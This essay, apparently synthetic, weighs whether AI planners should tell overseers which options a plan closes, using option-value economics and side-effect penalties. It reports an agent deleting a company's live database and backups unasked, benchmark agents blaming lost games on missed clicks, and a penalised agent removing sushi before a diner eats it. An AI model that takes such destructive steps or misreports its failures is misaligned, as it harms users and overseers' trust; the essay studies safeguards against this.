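# Should AI planners tell their overseers when a plan is using up options?

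## Plans, overseers and the options a plan uses up

An AI planner is a system that chooses a sequence of actions towards a goal. Today it is usually an AI agent, a program that runs on a language model and can also carry out the actions, such as editing a file, placing an order or changing a record. It reads the result of each action and then picks the next. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with a small example from 2025, when the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine, with instructions to stock it, set the prices and make a profit. Claude found the speciality drinks that staff wanted and adjusted the stock to their tastes. But it also repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost, and by the end of the month the machine had lost money. Anthropic could change those prices the next morning, but agents now also take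 actions that nobody can reverse so quickly.

The overseer is the person or body entitled to approve, change or stop what the planner does. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists what an overseer can do: set the goal, approve the plan, confirm a transaction, monitor the work, step in while it runs, inspect the result, or investigate an incident afterwards. One person can do nearly all of this on a short task, but nobody can approve every action on a long one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts this and recommends human decisions at points chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work over long periods, goes further and says that unattended work rules out reviewing each action before it runs.

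Between giving an instruction and seeing the result, an overseer knows mostly what the agent reports. The question is whether those reports should include the options the plan uses up and the assumptions it depends on.

### How a plan can go well and still run out of options

The *option space* is the set of courses of action still open to a party at a given time. Every plan shrinks it, for example by spending money or signing a contract. Usually this is harmless, and often it is the purpose of the plan. It becomes a problem when the measures people use to judge progress don't show the loss.

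In the puzzle game Sokoban, for example, the player pushes boxes onto goal squares and cannot pull them. *PACE* (2026), a paper on the timing of decisions in long tasks, points out that a box pushed into a corner stays there for good, whereas the player of a sliding-tile puzzle can undo any mistake. The push that traps the box is legal and may even move it closer to its goal.

*LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on games in which a move can use up options needed later. In one of them, Bolt Unscrew, screws hold a stack of boards in place, and each removed screw has to go into one of a few spare holes. If the move releases no board, the hole stays occupied, and the level is lost once every spare hole is full. The game gives no warning, and later moves stop working. On one hard level, an agent had removed four boards after three moves and had two holes free, the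 same as in a verified solution. The solution's next move released three more boards and reopened a hole. The agent instead filled the remaining holes and got stuck with 20 of the 24 boards still attached. It followed the same path in 10 of 12 retries.

Most of these were not slips. With one free hole left, three quarters of the agents' moves filled it and immediately ended the level. In 28 of 55 such fatal moves, the agent's stated reason was that the move would release a board. When Zhang and colleagues let an agent continue from 24 boards that were already lost, in two thirds of the runs it blamed the rejected moves on missed clicks.

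People miss these losses too. The human player in the study hit a dead end in 52 of 69 attempts at Bolt Unscrew levels, and in another game played a median of five moves on a board that was already unwinnable. The player eventually solved everything, and the strongest agent, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, solved every set of levels except the hardest Bolt Unscrew set, so agents can learn to play such games well. But someone watching for progress will probably miss the loss when it happens.

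*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical result that helps to explain why. It considers a planner that scores each available action by how good it looks now and takes the one with the highest score. Suppose action A scores above action B. Then for any number *M*, however large, there is a possible world, consistent with those scores, in which this planner gets no reward and a better plan gets at least *M*. This can happen in two steps, if A leads to a state where no action brings any reward and B leads to one where the next action brings a reward of *M*. The result describes a worst case and does not show how common such traps are. The paper's experiments mainly used a small, older model, Llama 3.1 8B. In them, all the planning methods performed equally well when forced to take a good first step, and all failed when forced into a trap.

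A planner that looks further ahead can avoid many traps of this kind, but it protects only its own route to its own goal. In a puzzle, nothing else matters. But an overseer may learn something new or change their mind about the goal, and then need options that the planner had no use for. For example, an agent told to move a company's data can finish the job perfectly and leave the company unable to reverse the move.

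### What counts as irreversible

An action is *irreversible* if its effects are impossible to undo, or if undoing them would take effort or resources out of proportion to the action. Most irreversible actions are of the second kind, since few effects are strictly impossible to undo.

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that a single call to the company's cloud host, Railway, also removed the backups and caused a 30-hour outage. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent had treated the deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

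Railway already gave users 48 hours to undo the same deletion if they made it from its dashboard. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine and used an older programming interface, where deletion took effect immediately. Railway has since recovered all the data and extended the 48-hour window to that interface. An agent could not have told from the word "delete" alone whether the action was reversible. That depended on the route the agent took and on who was trying to reverse it, since the host could restore the data when the customer could not.

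### Lost flexibility and fragility

An overseer might want to know about two properties of a plan. *Lost flexibility* means that choices that used to be open are gone or much harder to make. *Fragility* is how badly the plan fails if its assumptions are false. The two often occur together and are easy to confuse, but plans for spent nuclear fuel show that a plan can have either without much of the other.

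Burying spent nuclear fuel gives up flexibility on purpose. In October 2026 the Finnish government licensed the world's first permanent repository for spent fuel, as eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026) reported. Disposal had not yet begun. Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026) describes the plan to seal the fuel in iron-and-copper canisters and leave them permanently in bedrock tunnels 400 to 450 metres down. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Waste* (2011) treats retrieval as a matter of degree. It stays possible long after monitoring ends, but it becomes harder with each phase and eventually requires a major engineering project. In return, a closed repository should stay safe without the active presence of people, so no later government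 has to guard it or pay for its upkeep.

That removes one very large assumption and makes the repository robust against neglect, but the rock and the canisters still have to behave as predicted. The Finnish regulator and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years since 2000 supervising and assessing the project.

The fuel is now in interim storage at the power plants. A plan to leave it there indefinitely would close off almost nothing, because a later generation could still bury the fuel, move it or find a use for it. But the plan works only while competent institutions look after the stores, and the fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years. An overseer who heard only about steps that are hard to reverse would worry about the repository and approve the storage plan with little scrutiny, even though it is fragile.

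The two properties affect each other. A false assumption does little harm while the plan is easy to reverse, but it may do a great deal of harm after that.

Assumptions would be easier to report if the planner could attach a reliable probability to each, but often nobody can. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research organisation RAND, uses the term *deep uncertainty* for situations in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. Nuclear waste arguably meets the last two conditions, because nobody can reliably estimate the odds that institutions will survive for thousands of years, and people disagree about how much a future society's freedom to dig the fuel up again is worth. For such cases RAND recommends plans that work acceptably across a wide range of futures,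 and that people can adjust as information comes in, over plans that are optimal for one best estimate.

### The option report

An *option report* is a message in which the planner tells the overseer which choices a plan closes, when and for whom, and under what conditions the plan fails. Many agents already issue *approval prompts*, which are requests to allow or refuse one pending action, but these can leave out what the action rules out. A planner can send an option report days before any action needs approval, while the overseer still has time to choose another plan.

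The idea has a precedent outside AI. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency notes that a radioactive waste disposal programme becomes less flexible over time and concludes that "in the interest of transparency this must be communicated to stakeholders". It also tested, with several national programmes, a chart showing how the ease and cost of retrieving the waste change from one phase to the next.

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) makes the closest proposal for AI agents. A reader can discard a chatbot's wrong answer, and nothing outside the conversation has changed. But an agent that makes an unverified assumption at its second step builds later steps on it, usually without recording that it was guessing, and an early irreversible action then limits which corrections remain possible. The paper's remedy includes a pause before high-impact commitments, in which the agent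 states exactly what it is about to do and what this will change. This covers only part of an option report, because it concerns the next action, and an option can disappear through a series of actions none of which looks like a commitment.

The timing of a report matters as much as its content. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) make the same criticism of checkpoints that come after a payment or message has gone out. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents they examined, 40 made clear how the agent gets access to its tools, 6 made clear where the checkpoints are, and 2 made clear how anyone would recover from a wrong action. These counts measure public documentation, and some systems may well have better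 controls than their documentation suggests. Shi and DiFranzo also warn against asking people for approval more often, because constant requests lead to fatigue and superficial consent. Option reports sent every few minutes could easily have the same effect.

### The database example

A small case makes it possible to put numbers on all this. The figures are in thousands of dollars.

An AI agent has copied a company's customer records to a new database. The new database is running, and the agent may now delete the old one. Keeping the old database for another month costs 20. If the new database proves faulty during that month, the company can switch back to the old one for 50. If the agent has deleted the old one, the company must rebuild the records for 500.

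| | Delete the old database now | Keep it for another month |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of keeping it | 0 | 20 |
| Further cost if the new database proves faulty | 500 | 50 |
| Further cost if it does not | 0 | 0 |

The agent is the planner, and the overseer is whoever at the company can tell it to wait. Every step so far has succeeded, and deleting the old database seems a tidy way to finish the job and save 20. But deletion also removes the cheap way to go back, which is a loss of flexibility. The plan is fragile because it assumes that the new database works. The agent's choice doesn't affect whether that assumption is true, only how much it would cost to be wrong.

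The table deliberately omits the probability of a fault. The agent may have a good estimate from many similar moves, or this may be the first move of its kind, in which case any figure would be close to a guess. The agent and its overseer may also disagree about outcomes that the table leaves out, such as the privacy risk of holding two copies of every customer's records.

Whether the agent should say anything before it deletes depends first on how much the lost option is worth, since some options are worth too little to mention. Real plans also close many options, at different times and for different people. This raises the questions of how to measure the loss and foresee it early enough to act, when it justifies interrupting the overseer, and how the agent should word its report. Another question is whether overseers make better decisions when they receive such reports and have reason to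 believe them.

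## What a lost option is worth

Economists learned to value a lost option while studying whether to develop wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, considered irreversible development when its benefits are uncertain and people will know more about it later. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, give the example of a canal through Everglades National Park. Building it would irreparably damage the park, but a government that waits a year can still build it. An analyst who only compares expected benefits with expected costs ignores this difference and so undervalues waiting.

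*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) explains this with an inequality for a choice over two periods. Suppose a government leaves the land alone for now and learns next year what development would be worth. It can then develop or preserve the land, whichever is better. The expected value of waiting is the average, over everything the government might learn, of the value of the better option, or E[max]. An analyst who instead averages the value of each option first and chooses today gets the larger of the two averages, or max[E]. E[max] is never smaller than max[E], and it is larger if the news could change the decision. The difference is the *quasi-option value*. Correcting for this value always favours waiting, because a government that has already developed the land can't use the news to change its decision.

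*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) illustrates this with a project that costs 1 and is equally likely to return 2 or 0. Its expected profit is zero, so the usual comparison gives no reason to start or to hold off. But an investor who waits to learn the return can skip the project if it would return 0. The investor then has an even chance of a profit of 1, so waiting is worth ½ before any discount for the delay.

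All of this depends on delay bringing new information. The OECD, in a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The result also depends on people's preferences. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to accept less in one period in return for more in another.

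### The factory example

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. They compared an investment opportunity to a financial call option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. This comparison gave *real options theory* its name. Siddiqui (2011) works through their two-period example in *TIØ 1*, a set of lectures on energy markets.

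A firm can spend 1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever at no running cost. The firm cannot resell the factory. A widget sells for 200 today. Next year the price will move to 300 or 100, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

If the firm builds now, it receives 200 this year and an average of 200 in every later year. That income is worth 2,200 today, so the expected profit is 600, and a standard appraisal would favour building. If the firm waits, it sees the new price before it spends anything. At a price of 300, the factory's income is worth 3,300 next year, which leaves a profit of 1,700. At 100, the income is worth only 1,100, so the firm doesn't build. Waiting therefore gives the firm an even chance of 1,700 next year, which is worth about 773 today.

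| Profit in today's money | Price rises to 300 | Price falls to 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 1,600 | −400 | 600 |
| Wait, and build only if the price rises | 1,545 | 0 | 773 |

Waiting is better by 173, and the whole gain comes from the bad case, where waiting saves the firm 400. In the good case, waiting costs the firm 55, because it loses 200 in first-year income and saves only 145 by paying a year later.

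Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, treats the lost opportunity as part of the cost of building. The firm spends 1,600 and uses up an opportunity worth 773, so the full cost is 2,373, more than the factory's value of 2,200. Pindyck uses a version with all the sums halved and finds that the firm should wait unless the chance of a price rise is above 88%.

The result no longer holds if the firm can undo its decision. Suppose it could return the factory next year for the full 1,600. Building now would then be worth 827 on average, while waiting would still be worth 773, so the firm should build now and return the factory if the price falls.

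Siddiqui's lectures also cover what Ben Bernanke called the *bad news principle*. If the price might rise to 400 instead of 300, both rows of the table improve by the same amount in the good case, so the gap between them stays at 55. Whether to wait therefore depends on how far the price might fall, not on how far it might rise. This suggests that the most informative thing an AI planner can report about a lost option is the bad case it would have protected against.

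### How large a margin to ask for

In the factory example, all the news arrives at once. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) considers a project whose value V moves up and down at random for as long as the firm waits. The project costs I, and the opportunity never expires. The firm's best policy is to pick a level V* and invest the first time the value reaches it. A higher level brings a larger profit, V* − I, but the value takes longer to reach it and may never do so.

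In this model, a promise to pay 1 when the project first reaches V* is worth (V/V*)ᵇ today. The number b measures how steeply the promise loses value as the firm raises its target. If b is 2, for example, doubling the target cuts the promise to a quarter of its value. The firm therefore chooses the V* that makes (V* − I)(V/V*)ᵇ as large as possible, which gives:

V* = [b/(b − 1)] I

Pindyck gives the formula for b:

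b = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}

Here r is the interest rate. The volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of the yearly change in the project's value. The payout, δ, is the yearly income from the finished project as a share of its value. The firm goes without this income while it waits.

Take a volatility of 20% and an interest rate and payout of 4% each. Then σ² is 0.04, r − δ is zero, and b is ½ + √(¼ + 2), which is 2. V* is therefore 2I. The firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost, whereas the ordinary rule would have it invest as soon as the value passed the cost. Other inputs at the same interest rate give different margins:

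| Volatility | Payout | Value needed, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 1.42 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.00 |
| 30% | 4% | 2.76 |
| 20% | 8% | 1.39 |

More uncertainty raises the margin, and a higher cost of waiting lowers it. Pindyck considered volatilities of 20% to 30% conservative for many projects.

The model's lesson for AI agents is that a small expected gain is a weak reason to take an irreversible step if useful information is on its way. The factor of two itself does not carry over to an agent's decisions, because the model assumes an opportunity that lasts forever and a value that drifts continuously, and few steps in an agent's plan fit those assumptions.

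In *Metis AI*, Li (2026) draws the stronger conclusion from this literature that AI systems built to maximise expected value have a structural bias towards irreversible action, because they treat each decision as a one-off calculation. One-off calculations do have this bias, but real options theorists also maximise expected value, and they do it over whole plans, including "wait, then decide". McDonald and Siegel describe investing today and investing tomorrow as mutually exclusive projects and say the firm should pick the better one. A planner that considers waiting, and correctly estimates what it would learn, has no such bias. The planner in Wang and colleagues' result could easily have it, because it scores only the next action.

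### Two quantities called option value

*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes two quantities that are both called option value. Quasi-option value is the value of learning to someone who waits. The Dixit-Pindyck value is a firm's overall gain from being able to wait, after subtracting the cost of delay.

In the factory example, suppose the firm waited a year, learned nothing and then built anyway. Its expected profit of 600 would arrive a year late and be worth 545 today. If the firm learns the new price before deciding, waiting is worth 773. The quasi-option value is the difference of about 227, which comes entirely from the chance to avoid building a factory that loses money. The Dixit-Pindyck value is 173 because it also subtracts the 55 lost by delaying.

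Each value has its own decision rule. If the Dixit-Pindyck value is above zero, the firm should wait. If it is zero, the ordinary rule applies. The quasi-option value is easier to misuse. A firm that compared this value, 227, directly with the 600 from building now would wrongly build. According to Traeger, the firm must first add the value of investing later without any news, here 545. The total is 773, which is more than 600, so the firm should wait.

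The quasi-option value can also be positive when it is better to act at once. In another of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and returns 4 or 0 with equal probability. Suppose the investor values a sum received next period at 60% of the same sum now. Investing later without learning the return first is worth 0.6, and learning it adds 0.3. The total of 0.9 is less than the 1 expected from investing immediately, so the investor shouldn't wait, and the Dixit-Pindyck value is zero.

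Traeger credits Mensink and Requate with showing in 2005 that the two concepts differ. Fisher had argued that they were equivalent, but the algebra works only if someone who ignored the coming news would also have waited. In the factory example, that person would build at once, because building now is worth 600 and waiting is worth 545, so the two values differ.

The choice between the Dixit-Pindyck value and the quasi-option value matters for an option report, because an overseer who sees only "option value: 227" cannot tell whether the planner has already subtracted the cost of waiting. Traeger considers the Dixit-Pindyck value the simpler guide to a decision, but prefers the quasi-option value, together with the value of investing later without new information, for showing the trade-off.

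### The price of keeping the old database

The database example now needs only a probability. Let p be the chance that a fault appears during the month. With storage at 20, switching back at 50 and rebuilding at 500, all in thousands of dollars, the expected costs are:

- Delete now: 500p
- Keep for a month: 20 + 50p

At a 10% chance of a fault, the expected loss is 50 if the agent deletes the old database and 25 if it keeps it. If p is the chance of a fault, the two losses are equal when 450p = 20, or p is about 4.4%. The agent should keep the database when p is higher than that and delete it when p is lower.

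In the 10% case, an agent that ignored what it could learn by waiting would rank the two choices in the wrong order. It would assume that it will delete the old database anyway, either now or in a month. A fault would then cost 500 on either date, and waiting would add 20. The agent would estimate an expected cost of 50 for deleting now and 70 for waiting.

The quasi-option value here is $45,000, because there is a 10% chance that the month's experience saves the company $450,000. Subtracting the $20,000 for storage leaves a net gain of $25,000. If the chance of a fault is only 2%, the quasi-option value falls to $9,000, which is less than the cost of storage, so the agent should delete. It could truthfully report that deletion destroys an option worth $9,000, but an overseer who waited for that reason would lose $11,000 on average.

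The 4.4% threshold is the cost of waiting divided by the extra loss the option prevents. If rebuilding cost 2,000 instead of 500, the threshold would drop to about 1%, so the agent may gain more from checking the cost of rebuilding than from refining its estimate of the fault rate.

The calculation also assumes that a month is long enough for any fault to show, but some faults might appear only when the company closes its yearly accounts. At a 10% fault rate, keeping the database for a month is worth the storage bill only if that would reveal at least 44% of faults. If the month passes without trouble, the remaining risk is probably lower, so a second month may not be worth the bill and needs a fresh calculation.

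### When the probability is a guess

The figure of 25 depends on the 10%, which real options theory doesn't supply. Pindyck shows that if a traded asset moves exactly in step with the project's value, an analyst can use that asset's price to value the option without assuming anything about the firm's attitude to risk. Assuming such an asset exists may be reasonable for an oilfield or a copper mine, but nobody trades an asset that tracks the health of one company's new database. Without one, the analyst also has to choose a discount rate, and Pindyck notes that no theory identifies the correct rate without restrictive assumptions about preferences.

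A single figure doesn't show how much of it is guesswork. An agent with records of a thousand similar moves and an agent that invented the 10% would both report 25. The threshold is more useful here because it depends only on the costs. The agent can tell the overseer that keeping the database is the better choice if the chance of a fault is above 4.4%, and the overseer may know enough about the new supplier to judge whether it is. Methods for choosing without probabilities start from thresholds like this.

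Wrongly deleting the database also costs the company more here than wrongly keeping it. Suppose the true chance of a fault is 10%, but the agent believes it is 1% and deletes. The company's expected cost is then 25 higher than necessary. If the true chance is 1%, but the agent believes it is 10% and keeps the database, the expected cost is 15.5 higher than necessary. The gap between the two grows with the cost of rebuilding, so an agent that is unsure of its probabilities has some reason to lean towards waiting when the possible loss is large.

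The calculated value of an option also depends on whose information the planner uses. Suppose the agent puts the chance of a fault at 2% and correctly concludes that deletion is cheaper. The overseer, however, knows of a 5% chance that a merger will force the company back to its old system this month, at the same costs as a fault. If the two events never coincide, the total chance of needing the old database is 7%. Deleting it then costs 35 and keeping it costs 23.5, so the company should keep it. The agent calculated correctly but assumed the company would never change its mind, so its figure left out some of the reasons an overseer might want the option. When nobody can put a value on those reasons, comparing the sets of options directly may be better.

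### What waiting costs

Waiting often changes the situation, although the models above assume it doesn't. Pindyck mentions a competitor about to enter a market with room for only one firm, and a patent or mineral lease about to expire. McDonald and Siegel allow for the chance that a project's value suddenly falls to zero while the firm waits, for example because a rival launches something better. This risk affects the margin in the same way as a higher interest rate. If opportunities vanish at a rate of 10% a year, the value needed in the earlier example falls from 2 times cost to about 1.46 times.

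The old database has a similar problem. As customers change their details in the new one, the old copy goes out of date, and after a few weeks the company may no longer be able to switch back for 50. A second copy also gives thieves another target. If it adds a 2% chance of a leak that costs 2,000, keeping it costs 40 more in expectation. The total rises from 25 to 65, so deletion, at 50, becomes the better choice.

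Acting and waiting can both be irreversible. A government that delays building a flood barrier keeps its money but may lose the land behind it, and one that builds the barrier cannot get the money back. If a planner calculates option value only for the action it is about to take, delay will seem to close no options. The planner needs to work out which options it would lose by acting and by waiting, and a single figure is safe to use only if it includes both.

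Siddiqui points out that when a firm doesn't know how hard a project will be, it may do best to start the first phase rather than wait, because it learns the cost by doing the work. A small first step can also keep a choice open. In one example from the lectures, a power company needs 100 megawatts of new capacity in each of two years. A single coal plant would cover both years at a total cost of 579 million dollars, including fuel and other running costs for ever. Two smaller oil plants would cost 611 million. But if the price of oil is going to rise or fall sharply after a year, the company can build one oil plant now and choose the cheaper fuel for the second year's capacity, which lowers the expected cost to 555 million.

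An agent can often do the same thing, for example by moving one department's records first or making the old database read-only before deleting it. If its report lists only "delete" and "wait", the figure may be correct for those two options but leave out a third that would lose less.

### When giving up options helps

All these calculations assume that nobody else reacts to the options a party holds. If so, an extra option can never do harm, because its holder can ignore it. Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that an extra option can do harm in bargaining, where the other side does react. In one of his examples, a house is worth 20,000 dollars to a buyer and 16,000 to its seller. Both know this, and they could settle on any price in between. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will lose 5,000 dollars if the buyer pays more than 16,000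 for the house. A price of 17,000 would now cost the buyer 22,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth, so the seller can no longer expect to get that price. The buyer has gained by giving up the option of paying more. This works only if the seller knows about the bet and the buyer cannot cancel it.

An agent that negotiates for a company can face the same choice. If it signs a three-year contract with a supplier, the company can no longer leave, and the supplier may offer a lower price because of that. A calculation that treats the supplier's behaviour as fixed counts the loss of the exit but misses the discount. It can therefore show a net loss when the contract is a net gain, and more careful probability estimates won't fix that error.

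However, it is easy to describe almost any irreversible step as a useful commitment after the fact. A planner that makes this argument should be able to name the other party and what that party will do differently. For the three-year contract, it would name the supplier and the size of the discount, and the overseer could then decide whether the discount is worth three years without an exit. For the database, it might name customers who agreed to the move on condition that the company permanently erased the old records. If the company made no such promise, deleting the old database doesn't change anyone's behavior, so it has no strategic benefit to set against the 25.

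## Measuring how much choice is left, and to whom

To estimate the value of an option, a planner needs some idea of why anyone would use it, and often nobody has one. For example, a company may want its old database back next year for a reason nobody has thought of yet. The planner can still compare the options open before an action with those open afterwards, but it then needs a rule for deciding which set offers more choice.

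### Ranking sets of options

Suppose someone prefers option x to option y. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) shows that whether having both is better than having x alone depends on why the set of options matters. If only the final choice counts, y adds nothing, because the person will pick x. If the person's tastes might change, or x might become unavailable, having both is better. If the set matters only for the freedom it gives, having both is again better, but x alone is no better than y alone, even though the person prefers x.

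The case of changing tastes goes back to Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. In this theory a set is at least as good as any of its subsets, and two sets combined can be strictly better than either. Kreps proved that people who rank sets in this way act as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes. In the simplest version, the value of a set A is a sum over those possible tastes:

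V(A) = Σₛ max u(a, s), taking the best option a in A for each taste s

This has the same form as the E[max] in the quasi-option value, except that the uncertainty is about the chooser's preferences. For example, next year a company may care mainly about cost or mainly about control over its data. A cloud host would be worth 10 in the first case and 2 in the second, and its own servers would be worth 4 and 9. Added across the two cases, the cloud host alone scores 12 and the servers alone score 13. Having both options available scores 19, because the company can pick whichever suits it at the time.

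These scores combine how serious a concern is with how likely it is to arise. The 9 for the servers could stand for a mild concern that is likely or a serious one that is unlikely. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, notes that the standard versions of the theory cannot separate tastes from beliefs, and proposes separating them by observing how people's rankings of sets change with circumstances. A planner that sees an overseer pay to keep an option open therefore can't tell whether the concern is mild but likely or serious but unlikely, and may do better to ask.

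A planner that knows nothing about future tastes might prefer to measure freedom alone. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a rule that does this and imposed three conditions:

- All sets with a single option offer the same freedom, since none of them offers a choice.
- Two options offer more freedom than either one alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing the same option from both, does not change which set ranks higher.

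The only rule that meets these conditions is to count the options. The sets {a} and {b} rank equally, so adding c to both shows that {a, c} and {b, c} do too. The sets {c} and {d} also rank equally, so adding b to both shows that {b, c} and {b, d} do too. Therefore {a, c} and {b, d} rank equally, although they share no options. The same steps work for sets of any size, and the second condition puts larger sets above smaller ones. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle".

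### Two copies on the same disk

The usual objection is that counting treats two nearly identical options as two. Suppose a company can recover its customer records from copy 1, from copy 2 on the same disk, or from paper files in another building. Copy 2 alone and the paper files alone rank equally because each is one option. Adding copy 1 to each keeps them equal, so {copy 1, copy 2} ranks the same as {copy 1, paper files}, even though a single disk failure would remove every option in the first set. In the PocketOS deletion, one call similarly removed both the database and its backups.

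The third condition is at fault, because how much an option adds depends on what is already in the set. One reply is to measure diversity, for example by counting groups of similar options or measuring how far apart the options are. Someone then has to decide which differences matter. The two copies are alike if the danger is a disk failure, but quite different if the danger is somebody overwriting copy 1 by mistake.

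Another reply is to consider possible future preferences and count an option only if someone might have reason to choose it. Kreps's sum already does this. In the hosting example, adding a second cloud host that is also worth 10 and 2 would leave the score at 12, whereas adding the servers raised it to 19. But this method requires a list of possible preferences, and if the planner omits one, it will undervalue the options that someone with that preference would want.

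Both replies bring back judgements about what people might care about, but pure counting has a worse problem when a planner reports on itself, because the number of options depends on how finely the planner describes them. "Restore the database" is one option, but it becomes two if the planner lists "restore it at noon" and "restore it at one o'clock" separately. A planner could therefore close an important option and still report a higher total.

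### Measures for AI agents

Between 2018 and 2020, AI researchers developed similar measures so that they could stop agents from causing needless damage without listing every kind of damage in advance. They worked with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. When the agent reduced what was still possible, they subtracted a penalty from its reward.

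Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave one such penalty. Let R(x, s) be how easily the agent can get from situation x to situation s. In the simplest version it is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it cannot. The penalty compares the current situation c with a baseline b, such as the situation if the agent had done nothing:

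penalty = average over all situations s of max[R(b, s) − R(c, s), 0]

This is the share of situations that the agent could have reached from the baseline and now cannot.

A room with two rows of four squares is small enough to work this out by hand. A box starts on the second square of the top row and the agent on the third. The agent has to move the box off its starting square. It can push the box but not pull it, and it cannot get between the box and the wall, so the box can never leave the top row. The box can therefore be in four places, and for each of these the agent can be in seven, which makes 28 situations. At the start, the agent can reach all of them.

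One push to the left clears the square but puts the box in the corner, where it stays permanently. The agent can then reach only the 7 situations with the box in that corner. Alternatively, it can walk round through the bottom row and push the box to the right. This takes five moves, but the agent can later push the box back, so it can still reach all 28 situations. Suppose the agent gets 50 points for the task and loses 1 for each move, and the penalty has a weight of 10.

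| | Push left into the corner | Walk round and push right |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | 1 | 5 |
| Situations still reachable | 7 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
| Penalty before weighting | 0.75 | 0 |
| Score without the penalty | 49 | 45 |
| Score with the penalty | 41.5 | 45 |

The penalty reverses the agent's choice. With a weight below about 5.3 it would not, so someone has to calibrate the weight.

Krakovna and colleagues ran a similar test in which the agent had to get past a box. Even the careful route was not fully reversible, because the agent ended up on the other side of the box and could not restore the exact starting position. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent could return to the start, was at its maximum on both routes, so the agent took the short one and pushed the box into the corner. With relative reachability, it took the longer route. Labeling a software tool "reversible"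 or "irreversible" has the same weakness as the simpler penalty, because the label does not distinguish a small permanent change from a large one.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, started from the fact that designers often give an agent the wrong goal and correct it later. The agent should therefore stay able to pursue a corrected goal, even though nobody knows yet what that will be. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and measures how much an action changes its ability to achieve each of them:

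Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in situation s and then pursued that goal as well as possible, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent divides the penalty by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), multiplies the result by a weight λ, and then subtracts the product from its ordinary reward.

In the small room, suppose there are four auxiliary goals, one for having the box on each square of the top row, and each counts as 1 if the agent can achieve it at all. If the agent does nothing, all four are attainable and the sum is 4. After the agent pushes the box into the corner, only one is attainable and the sum is 1. The penalty is therefore 3, or 0.75 after dividing by 4, the same as before.

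The choice of auxiliary goals mattered surprisingly little. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and in their version of the box test five were enough to keep the box out of the corner. They concluded that abilities to achieve different goals tend to be correlated, so protecting some of them also protects others nobody has listed. But they used tiny grids, where a box in a corner interferes with a large share of all possible goals. Losing a customer database would affect very few goals picked at random from everything a company might want, so a company's planner would probably need a list of goals closer to its overseer's concerns.

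Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, 2020) gave a more direct reason for keeping options open: someone may want the agent to do another job in the same place afterwards. They rewarded the agent for being able to complete a future task that starts where the current one ends. In their main tests, the future task was to reach a randomly chosen situation. The reward worked even when the current task required irreversible steps, such as collecting coins that then disappeared. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to the start lost that reward when it collected the first coin, and then had no reason to keep boxes away from the walls.

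Checking every situation takes more computation and memory in larger worlds. Exact relative reachability needs a figure for every pair of situations, and the exact future-task method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. Turner and colleagues expected their method to scale better because the agent only has to learn how well it can achieve each auxiliary goal. An approximation of the future-task method, using a small neural network, caused about one side effect per game on that puzzle, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward. A planner that deals with a real company can't list every situation, so it has to choose which future tasks to check, and an option report should name those tasks.

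### Fewer options than what?

Every one of these measures compares the present with a baseline, and a poorly chosen baseline can make an agent behave strangely. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in 2018 with a conveyor-belt restaurant, where a dish of sushi moves towards a diner and the agent has to cross the room. When the baseline was the world as the agent found it, the eaten sushi counted as a loss, so agents took the dish off the belt before the diner could eat it.

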